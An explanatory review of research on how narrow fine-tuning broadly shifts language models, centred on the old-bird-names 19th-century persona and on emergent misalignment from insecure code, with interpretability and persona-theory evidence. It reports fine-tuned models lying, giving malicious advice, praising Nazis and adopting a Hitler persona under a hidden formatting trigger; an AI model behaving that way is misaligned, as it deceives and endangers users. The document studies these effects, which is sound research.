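# Broad non-moral shifts in language models after narrow fine-tuning

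## The old-bird-names result and the question it raises

A language model fine-tuned only on outdated bird names can start to answer unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century. When asked how many states the United States has, it may answer 38. Jan Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, after training OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on questions and answers about bird species. Researchers have found many similar results, in which training on one subject changes a model's behaviour on many others. The best-known ones involve harm, as when a model learns to write unsafe computer code and then gives malicious advice to people who never mentioned code. Because bird names are harmless, they are a useful test for theories about why these shifts happen.

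### The data, the questions and the answers

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) reused the original training data and described it in detail. Each example is one short exchange in which the user asks for the name of a bird species and the assistant replies with only a name. The replies come from a list of 208 American bird names that appear in John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) and have since dropped out of use, such as "Arctic Yager" and "Black-capped Titmouse" (now the black-capped chickadee). No example mentions a year, a machine, a government or an opinion.

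Clarke and colleagues used ten test questions, none of them about birds, and took seven word for word from the original study. Some of the ten have answers that depend on the date, such as how many states are in the US or what the recent advances in military technology are. Others ask for an opinion, such as how nations should manage immigration or how men and women should divide labour. One asks which inventions will most change everyday life over the next twenty years. A modern assistant and a person from 1880 would answer nearly all of these differently.

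Owain Evans, who directs the research nonprofit Truthful AI and took part in the original work, described the answers in the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. If the user asks for a recent scientific invention, the model names something like the electric telegraph. It sometimes writes in a period style, and it expresses some of the period's typical beliefs about gender.

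*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports the answer of 38 states. The US had 38 states from 1876 to 1889, but only 26 in 1838, the date of Audubon's book. One answer is weak evidence, though it suggests that the model picked up a vague sense of the 19th century, in which the telegraph is new and Colorado is already a state, rather than simply the date of the source.

Evans told 80,000 Hours that the team found the old-bird-names effect by accident while trying to understand other strange findings, and that it is "not a fully reliable effect". According to Clarke and colleagues, the original study found a broad 19th-century persona (a consistent pattern of behaviour that reads like a character's) in GPT-4.1, a much weaker effect in an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), and no significant effect in Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba.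 The claim is therefore that this shift can happen, and that it was strong in at least one capable model.

### How a narrow dataset could change anything else

Developers build an assistant in stages, starting with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict how text continues across a huge collection of books, articles, code and forum posts. Marks and colleagues point out that continuing a speech by Barack Obama requires some model of Obama, and continuing a story about two rivals for a job requires some model of what each wants. A pretrained model can therefore write in many voices, presumably including a 19th-century naturalist's.

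In post-training, which comes next, the developer formats text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", then adjusts the model until the Assistant's lines are helpful, accurate and harmless. In this sense the Assistant is a character in a transcript, and the model produces the character's lines. The distinction matters because a model can contain plenty of correct information about the present day and still write lines for a character who lives in 1880.

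Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. A narrow dataset, like the bird names, covers one subject or task. The training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the desired reply more probable. The model uses the same parameters to answer questions about banking and warfare, so training on bird names can change those answers too.

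But the model could have learned to use old names for birds and otherwise behave as before. Neural networks can learn very specific, almost memorised behaviours, as Evans noted in the same interview. Nothing in the bird data penalised this narrow solution or rewarded talk of telegraphs, yet something favoured a broad shift, meaning a change in behaviour on subjects absent from the fine-tuning data.

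Some of the evidence about what that something is comes from models' activations, the long lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text. A direction, or feature, is a pattern in those numbers that tracks a concept or trait. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns that control a model's character traits. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a search for such patterns in GPT-4o, an earlier model. The search used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into parts that people can often interpret.

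A pattern might grow stronger alongside a behaviour without helping to cause it. Researchers test this by steering the model. They replace the activations *h* at some point in the network with *h* + *αv*, where *v* is the direction being tested, and see what the model writes. If the direction controls the trait, a positive *α* should strengthen it and a negative one should weaken it. However, OpenAI found that responses sometimes became incoherent or stopped abruptly at strengths high enough to change the behaviour.

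### Measuring a shift

Behaviour is in-domain if it concerns the subject of the fine-tuning data and out-of-domain otherwise. For the bird-name model, calling a chickadee a titmouse is in-domain, while saying that the US has 38 states is out-of-domain. The two need to be separated more carefully when the training data is harmful. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) note that it is unsurprising when a model trained on bad medical advice gives more of it. Their benchmark assigns every test item to one of 15 subject areas and discards the items that match the training data. For example, it excludes requests for malware when the model was trained on insecure code.

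In-domain and out-of-domain behaviour tend to rise together. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that, when training updates every layer of the model, the two rates for a given pair of domains fall on roughly the same line across model families and sizes. The rates are compared on a probit scale, which stretches out values near 0% and 100%. Developers who train this way generally can't limit the spread just by adjusting the training settings without also weakening the behaviour in the trained domain.

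Researchers rarely read thousands of answers by hand, so they usually score them with an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers against written instructions. Clarke and colleagues had their judge label each answer as ordinary or 19th-century. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for datasets like the bird names. The judge in that study gave each answer 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1 according to how clearly the answer showed the behaviour.

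Clarke and colleagues had a person check 220 answers that their judge had labelled 19th-century, all from Gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model. This rater found a coherent 19th-century persona in only 55.5% of them. Much of the rest contained archaic or historical fragments with no consistent character. On a subsample of 40, the same rater accepted 47.5% and a second, stricter rater accepted 27.5%. A high "persona rate" therefore probably overstates how often the answers show a coherent character, at least in small models. This matters for choosing between theories, because scattered archaic fragments look more like loose association among old words than the work of an imagined speaker.

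### The insecure-code experiment

The best-known broad shift is emergent misalignment, a shift towards harmful or malicious behaviour after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues discovered it in GPT-4o before the bird-names result. They fine-tuned the model on 6,000 coding exchanges in which the user asks for ordinary code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without warning the user. The team removed all comments from the data and searched for any mention of security, according to the reviewers' reports and authors' replies for *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the journal article on the experiment. The words "kill" and "exploit" do not appear in the data.

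The resulting model sometimes praised Nazis, lied in response to factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the original misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions the original team selected after seeing results, and 6% on 48 preregistered questions. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it consistently, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The 19th-century behavior also appears in some models and not in others.

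Betley and colleagues compared their insecure-code model with "jailbroken" models, which comply with harmful requests, and found that the two behaved very differently. The insecure-code model gives harmful answers to harmless questions.

Two control datasets help to locate the cause. One pairs the same requests with secure code, and models trained on it do not become broadly misaligned. The other keeps the insecure code but has the user ask for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a computer security class. Most of the misalignment disappears, even though the assistant's replies are the same, so the code alone can't explain it. The natural reading is that adding security holes unasked suggests someone who deceives users, while adding them on request suggests someone who follows instructions.

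One of the journal's anonymous referees objected to this reading, suggesting that a benign request might act as a strong cue that overrides the generalisation, with no perception of deception involved. Later work also complicates the reading. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the requested insecure code and found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. When they wrapped the same questions in classroom wording that resembled the training prompts, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero under both conditions, and GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%. If the user's permission fully explained away the bad code, a reminder of that permission should not have made the misalignment reappear.

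### Is malice special?

A value-neutral trait, such as a speaker's era or taste in music, is neither a virtue nor a vice in itself. We can use this term to sort the known results into three cases.

Fine-tuning on morally neutral data can produce a morally neutral shift. The answers about the telegraph and the 38 states are examples, since they are outdated but not immoral.

Neutral data can also produce a value-laden shift. In the starkest example, researchers trained a model on 90 harmless questions and answers about biographical details, such as a fondness for Wagner, that each fit many people but together fit only Adolf Hitler. The model then gave its name as Hitler and voiced Hitler's politics, which the researchers had deliberately kept out of the data. In another version, they mixed in 3,000 ordinary examples and marked the 90 with a distinctive formatting instruction. Dubiński and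 colleagues found that when a test question carried that instruction, 31% of replies to "What is your name?" contained "Hitler", and 11% of answers to the standard misalignment questions were misaligned. The bird names also caused a moral change, since the same 208 names that led to the answers about the telegraph led to outdated views about women.

Fine-tuning a model on bad data in one area can make it behave badly in others, as happens with insecure code. OpenAI got the same kind of result by fine-tuning a model on incorrect car maintenance advice. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the model listed robbing a bank first.

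A few datasets are hard to classify as moral or non-moral. One trains a model to recommend notoriously bad films, food and music. Bad taste isn't usually considered immoral, but training on this dataset produced a small amount of emergent misalignment. Evans told 80,000 Hours that it was unclear whether the result should count as emergent misalignment. He guessed that it happens because recommending a terrible film may be the worst thing a malicious character can do when asked about films.

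The idea that vices go together, so that a model that learns one picks up the rest, could explain emergent misalignment, but it can't explain why a model trained on old bird names says there are 38 states. If an era can spread from bird names to military technology much as malice spreads from code to medical advice, malice may be just one of the things that training can shift broadly. That doesn't necessarily follow, because similar effects can have different causes, and a real cluster of vices could exist alongside a separate mechanism for eras. Domingues and colleagues describe the reason narrow data generalises so broadly as still contested, and there are three competing explanations.

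The bad-traits view is that bad traits are linked inside the model, so training one raises the others. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) supports this view with evidence that the structure involved exists before fine-tuning. The inferred-speaker view, which Marks and colleagues call the persona selection model, is that training changes the model's estimate of who is speaking, when and where, and that the other behaviour follows from that estimate. The data-similarity view, which is close to the position of *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), is that a shift spreads according to similarity and correlation between the training data and the test prompts, and that no inferred speaker is needed to explain it.

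The bird-names result challenges the bad-traits view most. Its defenders have to either treat the 19th-century answers as a separate phenomenon or explain what answering as if in the 19th century has in common with showing a bad trait.

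## The view that broad shifts come from a cluster of bad traits

The bad-traits view has a precedent in personality psychology. Narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people) tend to occur together. Psychologists call them the Dark Triad and attribute the overlap to a "dark core", a tendency to pursue one's own benefit whatever harm it does to others. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned leading language models on questionnaires that psychologists use to measure such traits. Training on as few as 36 items changed the models' behaviour on other tests, in ways that resembled the antisocial profiles of human participants. This spread is less surprising than the spread from insecure code, because the items describe an unpleasant person outright.

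If human writing reflects a dark core, a model trained on that writing could have learned one too, which would link the model's vices as this view requires. The best evidence that models have learned such a core comes from studying their internals.

### The toxic persona feature

A single number among a model's activations rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise. A sparse autoencoder rewrites all the numbers at one point in the network as a sum of a few items from a very large catalogue. It approximates the activations *x* as

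*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

where *b* is a constant, each *d* is a fixed direction and each *f* is the strength of one feature. Researchers train the autoencoder to reproduce *x* accurately while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. Since only a few features are active on any given word, people can often work out what a feature tracks by reading the passages that activate it most.

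In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance, then compared the original and fine-tuned models' activations on 44 questions that might elicit misaligned answers. They ranked the features by how much their activation had increased and tested the top 1,000 by steering. Ten features controlled misalignment especially strongly.

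The strongest of them, feature #10, is most active on passages where morally questionable characters speak, so the team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. The change in this one feature separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the team's comparison. The feature's activation had already risen when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the misalignment score was still zero, so it could serve as an early warning.

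Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. Because these scores carry much less information than 6,000 written examples of bad advice, the result suggests that general badness is already available in the model and that training only has to strengthen it.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the search selected features for their effect on misalignment, so it was bound to find features related to misalignment and would have left out a feature for the 19th century, however important that feature might be elsewhere. Second, most of the other nine features don't represent vices. Several track sarcasm, and others track fiction, understatement or scathing reviews. These are styles in which terrible advice is normal, a looser grouping than a dark core.

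### A shared core that exists before fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona feature by studying models that already misbehaved. Nadaf looked for the structure responsible in a copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that had not been fine-tuned to misbehave. The model processed the same response twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected only how the speaker was described.

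Nadaf repeated this in four unrelated domains, including code and sports, and kept the four directions in each that best captured the difference. The structure is "low-rank", meaning that a few directions are enough to describe it, even though the model's activations have 5,120 dimensions. On a scale where identical sets of directions score 1, the sets from different domains overlapped by 0.513 on average, compared with about 0.0008 for random sets. The model therefore represents a reckless programmer and a reckless sports adviser similarly. Writing style doesn't explain this, since about 82% of the core shared across domains lay outside a comparable core for style.

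To test whether the core matters, Nadaf deleted it from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. This replaces the activations *h* with *h* − *VV*ᵀ*h*, where the columns of *V* are the core's directions. Broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while deleting the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. In the opposite test, Nadaf added the core to the untouched model at increasing strengths, and the misalignment rate rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%. At least 98% of the answers were still coherent. A random vector of equal size had no effect.

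This is the best causal evidence for the view, because the structure existed before the fine-tuning. But deleting the core also eliminated the behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach, as the model's score for giving bad advice in the trained domain fell from 0.902 to zero. So it isn't clear whether Nadaf removed a link between vices or the model's ability to play a bad character at all. Deleting the core while an already misaligned model wrote its answers removed only 36% of the misalignment. All of these measurements come from one model.

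*An Emergent Mirage* (2026), however, reports only limited evidence for stable internal signatures of emergent misalignment. The internal changes oscillated regardless of whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. Nadaf replies that this analysis is correlational and has no baseline.

For the bird names, the main limitation is that Nadaf contrasted a reckless speaker with a cautious one, which is already close to contrasting bad with good. The comparison cores were for style and topic, and none was for a neutral fact about the speaker, such as living in 1880. The model could contain an equally compact core for such a fact.

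### Which features rise, and which data raises them

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the feature search in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. It compared models trained on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice with models trained on good advice in the same field, so changes due to the subject alone should cancel out. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role play rose, while features for refusal, empathetic language, responding to a crisis and being an assistant fell. Most of the features with the largest changes had no obvious connection with alignment and tracked things like conversation structure.

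One feature in Google's Gemma 3 27B is active on requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant. Steering with it made 62.08% of the model's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. Among the features whose activation had risen, about a fifth of those the researchers selected for their meaning could induce misalignment, while randomly selected ones almost never did.

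To look for where these features might have come from, Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for the ones that activated them most strongly. They found documents about villains, manipulation and coercive control, often from fan sites and opinion blogs. The sarcasm features were activated by mocking text on almost any subject.

Fine-tuning on these documents didn't cause emergent misalignment, as it should have if badness were all that mattered. The team had a model write a fitting user request for each document, then trained on the document, lightly cleaned up, as the assistant's reply. The highest misalignment rate was 4.58%, in a run where 32% of the answers were incoherent. But when Gemma 3 was trained on new question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote, inspired by the same documents, its misalignment rate reached 10.42%, with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent.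 The rate reached only 3.96% when the pairs were inspired by random documents, so the villainous content does contribute.

One explanation is that a story about a villain, even when it follows a request, gives the model no example of the assistant behaving badly. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a persona from pretraining to the assistant's role, and that question-and-answer pairs are an efficient way to specify that persona. They leave open whether the effect comes from the question-and-answer form or from some quality of machine-written text.

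There is some evidence that broad misalignment doesn't require training on machine-written text. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on human-written answers to chemistry questions from StackOverflow and found broad misalignment. The most downvoted answers caused more of it than the most upvoted ones, which fits the bad-traits view. However, the upvoted answers also caused some, and it's hard to see what bad trait a model would learn from them.

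### Why training would favour general badness

*Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Anna Soligo and colleagues, 2026) investigates why models seldom learn only the narrow behaviour, such as giving bad medical advice while otherwise behaving well. According to Zhang and colleagues, it found that training reaches general misalignment much more easily than narrow misalignment, as measured by efficiency and stability. A solution is efficient if it fits the training data well with a small change to the model, and stable if it still fits when the parameters are slightly disturbed.

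The bad-traits view offers a natural explanation for this. If a direction for general harmfulness already exists, training can strengthen it. A narrow solution is more complicated to learn because it has to strengthen that direction only for medical questions.

Zhang and colleagues tried to train a model that avoided the general solution. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, varying the learning-rate schedule between runs. They looked for a run that learned the advice at least as well as another but stayed clearly better aligned elsewhere. Apparent differences shrank as they sampled more answers, and no convincing case remained. This is modest support because, as they acknowledge, the runs may all have converged on the same solution.

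If general solutions are easier to reach, that helps explain broad shifts of any kind, not just bad ones. For example, writing as someone from the 19th century is simpler than combining 19th-century names for birds with 21st-century knowledge of everything else. The argument from ease therefore supports the bad-traits view only when combined with evidence that vices in particular share a structure.

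### One cluster or several?

Domingues and colleagues designed their benchmark to separate different kinds of misalignment. It scores eight behaviours:

- abusive content
- anti-human sentiment
- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- other dangerous content
- deception
- discrimination
- hallucination
- sycophancy

They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and, for each of the 104 combinations, measured how far each behaviour had moved towards its worst possible rate. The shift is (*r*′ − *r*)/(1 − *r*), where *r* is the rate before fine-tuning and *r*′ is the rate after. A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now always shows the behaviour.

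They then estimated how many independent dimensions these shifts have, using the participation ratio, (Σ*λ*)²/Σ*λ*², where each *λ* is the amount of variation along one axis. The ratio would be near 8 if the eight behaviours were unrelated and 1 if they always moved together. It was 1.63. A single axis, along which all eight behaviours rise together, accounted for 77.5% of the variation. The second axis, mostly deception, accounted for 9.8%, and the third, mostly CBRN, for 4.1%.

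The way these results were calculated weakens the apparent evidence for one cluster with two loose members. Domingues and colleagues first subtracted each dataset's average profile, which leaves only the differences between models trained on the same data. Those differences were very large, with an average shift of 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The common axis may therefore largely reflect that some models change easily in every respect, rather than that one bad trait brings the others with it.

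The profiles varied. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight standard misalignment questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Across the eight models, fine-tuning on the insecure-code dataset gave an average score of 0.00 on the standard questions but raised discrimination by an average of 0.18. Wang and colleagues had found similar variation when steering GPT-4o. The toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, whereas a feature for satire did cause factual errors.

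A benchmark made up entirely of bad behaviours can't show whether badness is what holds them together. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, included good and neutral traits as well. They raised 24 traits one at a time in three models, by prompting and by training, and measured what happened to the others. A factor analysis of 19 of the traits found three groups:

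| Group | Traits that rise together | Traits that fall as these rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narcissism, power-seeking, claiming superintelligence, appetite for risk, sycophancy | None prominent |
| 2 | Agreeableness, caring about the user, caring about animals | Punitiveness, spitefulness, neuroticism |
| 3 | Honesty and humility, cooperation, rule-based ethics | None prominent |

The vices don't form one group here. Power-seeking is grouped with an appetite for risk, which isn't a vice in itself, and spitefulness is in a different group. The method is somewhat biased against finding a single cluster, because its varimax rotation keeps the groups uncorrelated and tends to break up any general factor. Still, the same three groups appeared in all three models.

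Some individual effects are harder to explain with the bad-traits view. Hunter and colleagues found that training a model to be cooperative made it more willing to comply with harmful requests, and training it on virtue ethics made it more spiteful. Even data they designed to teach no particular trait made Qwen3.5-9B refuse fewer harmful requests and care less about the user. Across all the trait training, this model's average drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between it and its base version, the model before post-training. Some of the apparent increase in bad traits may therefore be a loss of what post-training had added.

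The loss of safety training can't be the whole explanation of emergent misalignment, because Wang and colleagues got similar rates from a version of GPT-4o that had never had any. But that loss does make a rise in several bad traits at once weaker evidence for a link between them than it first seems. Nadaf found a comparable baseline in the first step of training, where ordinary chat data moved the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than insecure code did. Intent made a small difference, and only when the code was the same.

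Misaligned models also differ in how they describe themselves. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets and asked each model whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI system. Models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports advice chose the misaligned system in 96–100% of runs. Models trained on insecure code or on harmful legal or security advice always chose the aligned one, although the legal and security models were among the most harmful of the six. In the activations, the direction for harmful behaviour was nearly at right angles to the direction for self-assessment. Weckauff and colleagues conclude that the datasets don't all produce the same malicious persona.

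There seems to be a strong shared tendency towards harmful behaviour, but it has separable parts and some of its apparent unity has other causes, so the idea of one tight cluster of bad traits is too simple.

### What the view predicts for data with no moral content

Many of the researchers whose evidence supports the bad-traits view also talk about personas. Wang and colleagues interpret feature #10 as a simulated character with consistent traits. Nadaf thinks the shared core represents who is writing, and that competently bad data changes the model's estimate of the author, which is almost the same as the inferred-speaker view. The two views overlap because a malicious speaker has a cluster of bad traits, so experiments with harmful data will usually fit both. They differ in that the bad-traits view links the behaviours by their badness, while the inferred-speaker view links them because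 the same kind of person, who needn't be bad, tends to do them.

Data with no moral content should therefore separate the two. On a strict reading of the bad-traits view, such data should cause no broad shift beyond the drift that almost any fine-tuning causes. The control models of Domingues and colleagues, nearly all trained on the same prompts as the misaligned ones but with good answers, appear to support this. Their average shift was −0.023, compared with 0.233 for the misaligned models. But the benchmark measures only bad behaviours, so a model with a broad non-moral shift, such as one that had started to recommend the telegraph, could pass most of it.

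The view implies that fine-tuning on the bird names shouldn't make the toxic persona feature more active, and that deleting the reckless-speaker core during fine-tuning shouldn't prevent the 19th-century answers. The outdated opinions about women are a partial exception, because a defender of the view could count them as a bad trait, which isn't true of the answer that there are 38 states. In Gemma 2 9B, the feature that Vetter and colleagues found most effective at inducing misalignment is about rigid moral rules on gender, and steering with it made 35% of answers misaligned.

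A defender of this view could instead say that models contain many clusters, such as one for vices and another for old-fashioned things. That would fit the bird-name results, but it would mean giving up the claim that the effects of narrow training spread because the traits involved are bad.

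## The view that the model infers who is speaking, when and where

The inferred-speaker view links old bird names to a count of 38 U.S. states because the same people would have used both, so it needs no special explanation for the bird names.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues published a detailed statement of this view in February 2026, crediting it to a line of writers going back to 2022. In their account, pretraining teaches a model a distribution over personas, a large set of possible speakers, some more probable than others. This set includes many guesses about what the Assistant might be like, and each later training example counts as evidence for or against them. If a developer trains the model to give output *y* to input *x*, the model shifts weight toward the guesses that predicted *y* and away from those that predicted something else.

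One proposed way to forecast a dataset's effect is to ask what sort of character would say *y* in response to *x*, and to expect the Assistant to become more like that character. Someone who inserts security holes into code unasked could be malicious, intent on sabotage or just sarcastic, so training on such code should strengthen all three traits. Someone who uses the old bird name "Arctic Yager" probably lives in the 19th century, so training on that name should make the Assistant more like a person of that period.

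After training, the model still has a distribution over characters rather than a single one, and the text of each conversation keeps shifting that distribution. The same model can therefore answer as a Victorian once and as a modern assistant the next time. Evans similarly described misaligned models to 80,000 Hours as a mixture in which the old helpful persona still sometimes appears. This fits what researchers see, but it also means that a low rate of strange answers is little evidence against the theory.

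### Evidence from training, activations and role-play

Some of the best evidence comes from training that describes a behaviour without demonstrating it. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model replied in German. It had learned a fact about a character and used it when writing as that character, which is hard to explain as a habit of word use spreading from one subject to another.

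Models' activations also support this view. Lu and colleagues found an "Assistant Axis", a direction in activation space with the Assistant at one end, close to helpful human professionals. Steering a model toward the other end seems to make it stop identifying as an AI. The same axis already exists in the pretrained versions of these models, so post-training apparently selected a region of an existing space of characters. Marks and colleagues warn that this kind of evidence may make their theory look better supported than it is, because researchers will mostly find patterns left over from pretraining if those are also the easiest to interpret.

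If the model is only writing lines for a character, its internal representation of which statements are true should stay the same. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found roughly this for historical figures such as Charles Darwin in 1882. They trained a truth probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations and separates true statements from false ones. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on 300 in-character answers for each of 15 historical personas. The model took on the right identity in 98.4% of answers. But on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, the false beliefs of each persona's era, such as the belief that an aether carries light, rose by only 0.05. When challenged, the model stood by only 14.2% of these claims, and it often backed down while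 staying in character.

The same tests gave different results for emergent misalignment. Sturgeon and colleagues found that false statements about historical evil, such as denials of atrocities, rose by 0.28 on the probe's scale, and that the misaligned model defended 56% of the false claims put to it. They suggest that role-play selects a persona, while emergent misalignment partly changes the model's beliefs about the world. This would make it harder to explain both with one account. However, the historical personas in this study came from explicit role-play, and a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) still named the character during testing. A model that starts answering as if it were in the 19th century after fine-tuning on bird names, without being told to play a role, might hold its beliefs more or less firmly.

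*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training a model explicitly on a bad character produced stronger misalignment, which carried over to more situations, than training it on incorrect answers. One would expect this if the character is what spreads, but the paper's evidence from activations is only correlational.

The most serious complaint is that the theory is too easy to fit to results after the fact. When Marks and colleagues posted their essay on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that most of their examples would have fit the theory equally well if the results had been the opposite. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so if models trained on it had stayed well behaved, a supporter could have said that this also confirmed the theory.

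Marks replied that the training data doesn't look like ordinary carelessness. Marks estimated that about a sixth of it consists of unprompted commands that let any user of a machine read, change or run a file. Marks also argued that the right test is whether malice becomes more common than it was before training, not whether it becomes likely. The critic still disagreed about the code but conceded that the bird names are harder to explain away. That would require a sizeable modern subculture that uses obsolete bird names for fun. The non-moral case is better evidence for the theory than the moral one because people can agree beforehand on which speaker the data suggests.

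### How complete the theory is

Marks and colleagues are confident that personas are an important part of how assistants behave, but much less sure that personas explain all of it. At one end of the range of possibilities they describe, the model is neutral, like an operating system, and only the character it simulates has goals. At the other end, the model has goals of its own and the Assistant is a mask. In between, training might create a simple mechanism that selects which character to show.

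One of their illustrations of this middle case involves dates. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, and a developer trains it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, so that no character ever lies. In the second case, someone who studied only the personas would miss the deception, because it comes from switching between them.

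Marks and colleagues also report a result that doesn't fit the simplest version of their theory. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which the user flips a coin to choose between a task the model prefers and a very harmful one. In one example, the model wrote "heads", which led to the preferred task, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The pretrained model it was built from typically gave the two about equal odds. Because the coin toss is part of the user's message, this result shows that training had changed more than the Assistant. One explanation they suggest is that the Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes.

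The theory may also hold less well as post-training becomes longer and heavier. Personas come from pretraining, and more post-training could produce behaviour that no character in the pretraining data would show. Marks and colleagues saw no sign of this during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they think it plausible.

### Why a narrow exception might be improbable

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Evans argued that training doesn't simply produce an assistant with one odd habit because such an assistant is improbable to begin with. A character who is malicious about Python code but helpful, honest and harmless about everything else would have a very weird personality, of a kind missing from the pretraining data, while a character who is bad in general is much more familiar. Evans added that nobody has a full explanation yet. The argument also applies to the bird names,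 since a person who uses bird names from 1838 but is modern in every other way is rare too.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, makes the argument exact. If *h* is a hypothesis about the speaker, its new probability is proportional to

*P*(*h*) × *P*(*y* | *x*, *h*)

where *P*(*h*) is the prior, the probability before the evidence, and the second term is the chance that such a speaker would answer *x* with *y*. The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. It allows for only three possible speakers, and every training example shows an old bird name.

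| Possible speaker | Prior | Chance of an old name, per example | After 1 example | After 2 | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern speaker | 0.989 | 0.05 | 83.3% | 21.7% | 1.5% | about 0% |
| 19th-century speaker | 0.01 | 0.9 | 15.2% | 71.2% | 89.5% | 90.9% |
| Modern speaker with old bird names only | 0.001 | 0.9 | 1.5% | 7.1% | 9.0% | 9.1% |

The ordinary modern speaker starts as by far the most probable hypothesis but becomes very improbable after three old bird names. The 19th-century speaker and the narrow exception both become more probable, but the ratio between them stays at 10 to 1 because they predict the old names equally well. More bird data can't separate them, so the difference between them comes entirely from the prior, which is what Evans's argument is about.

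Data on other subjects can distinguish the 19th-century speaker from the narrow exception. Suppose the next training examples are modern answers to questions about medicine or transport, and that the 19th-century speaker has a 0.05 chance of giving each one, while the narrow exception has a 0.9 chance. Each answer then divides the odds of the 19th-century speaker relative to the narrow exception by 18. After one answer, the exception is ahead by about 64% to 36%, and after five, the odds in its favour are roughly 189,000 to 1. The ordinary modern speaker remains unlikely because it still doesn't explain the old bird names. The model should therefore keep using those names but stop giving 19th-century answers on other subjects, such as the telegraph. This is one reason to expect that mixing in generic data would narrow a shift.

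The example also suggests why models differ. A model that hasn't learned that the names are old can't infer from them that the speaker is from the 19th century. Evans made a similar point to 80,000 Hours, saying that weaker models trained on insecure code show less misalignment perhaps because they can't identify what makes an undisclosed security hole deceptive. There is also some evidence that the result depends partly on what the model was like before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues could predict a model's alignment scores on particular questions after narrow fine-tuning from the activations those questions produced beforehand.

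Models seem to add up evidence about a speaker in roughly this way when the evidence is in the prompt. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B harmless biographical facts about Hitler, without any fine-tuning. The model began to identify as Hitler after five to ten facts, and reached the halfway point at about six. Its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53. The share of Hitler answers followed an S-shaped curve, staying near zero at first, then climbing quickly and levelling off. Bayes' rule predicts this shape when each fact multiplies the odds by about the same amount.

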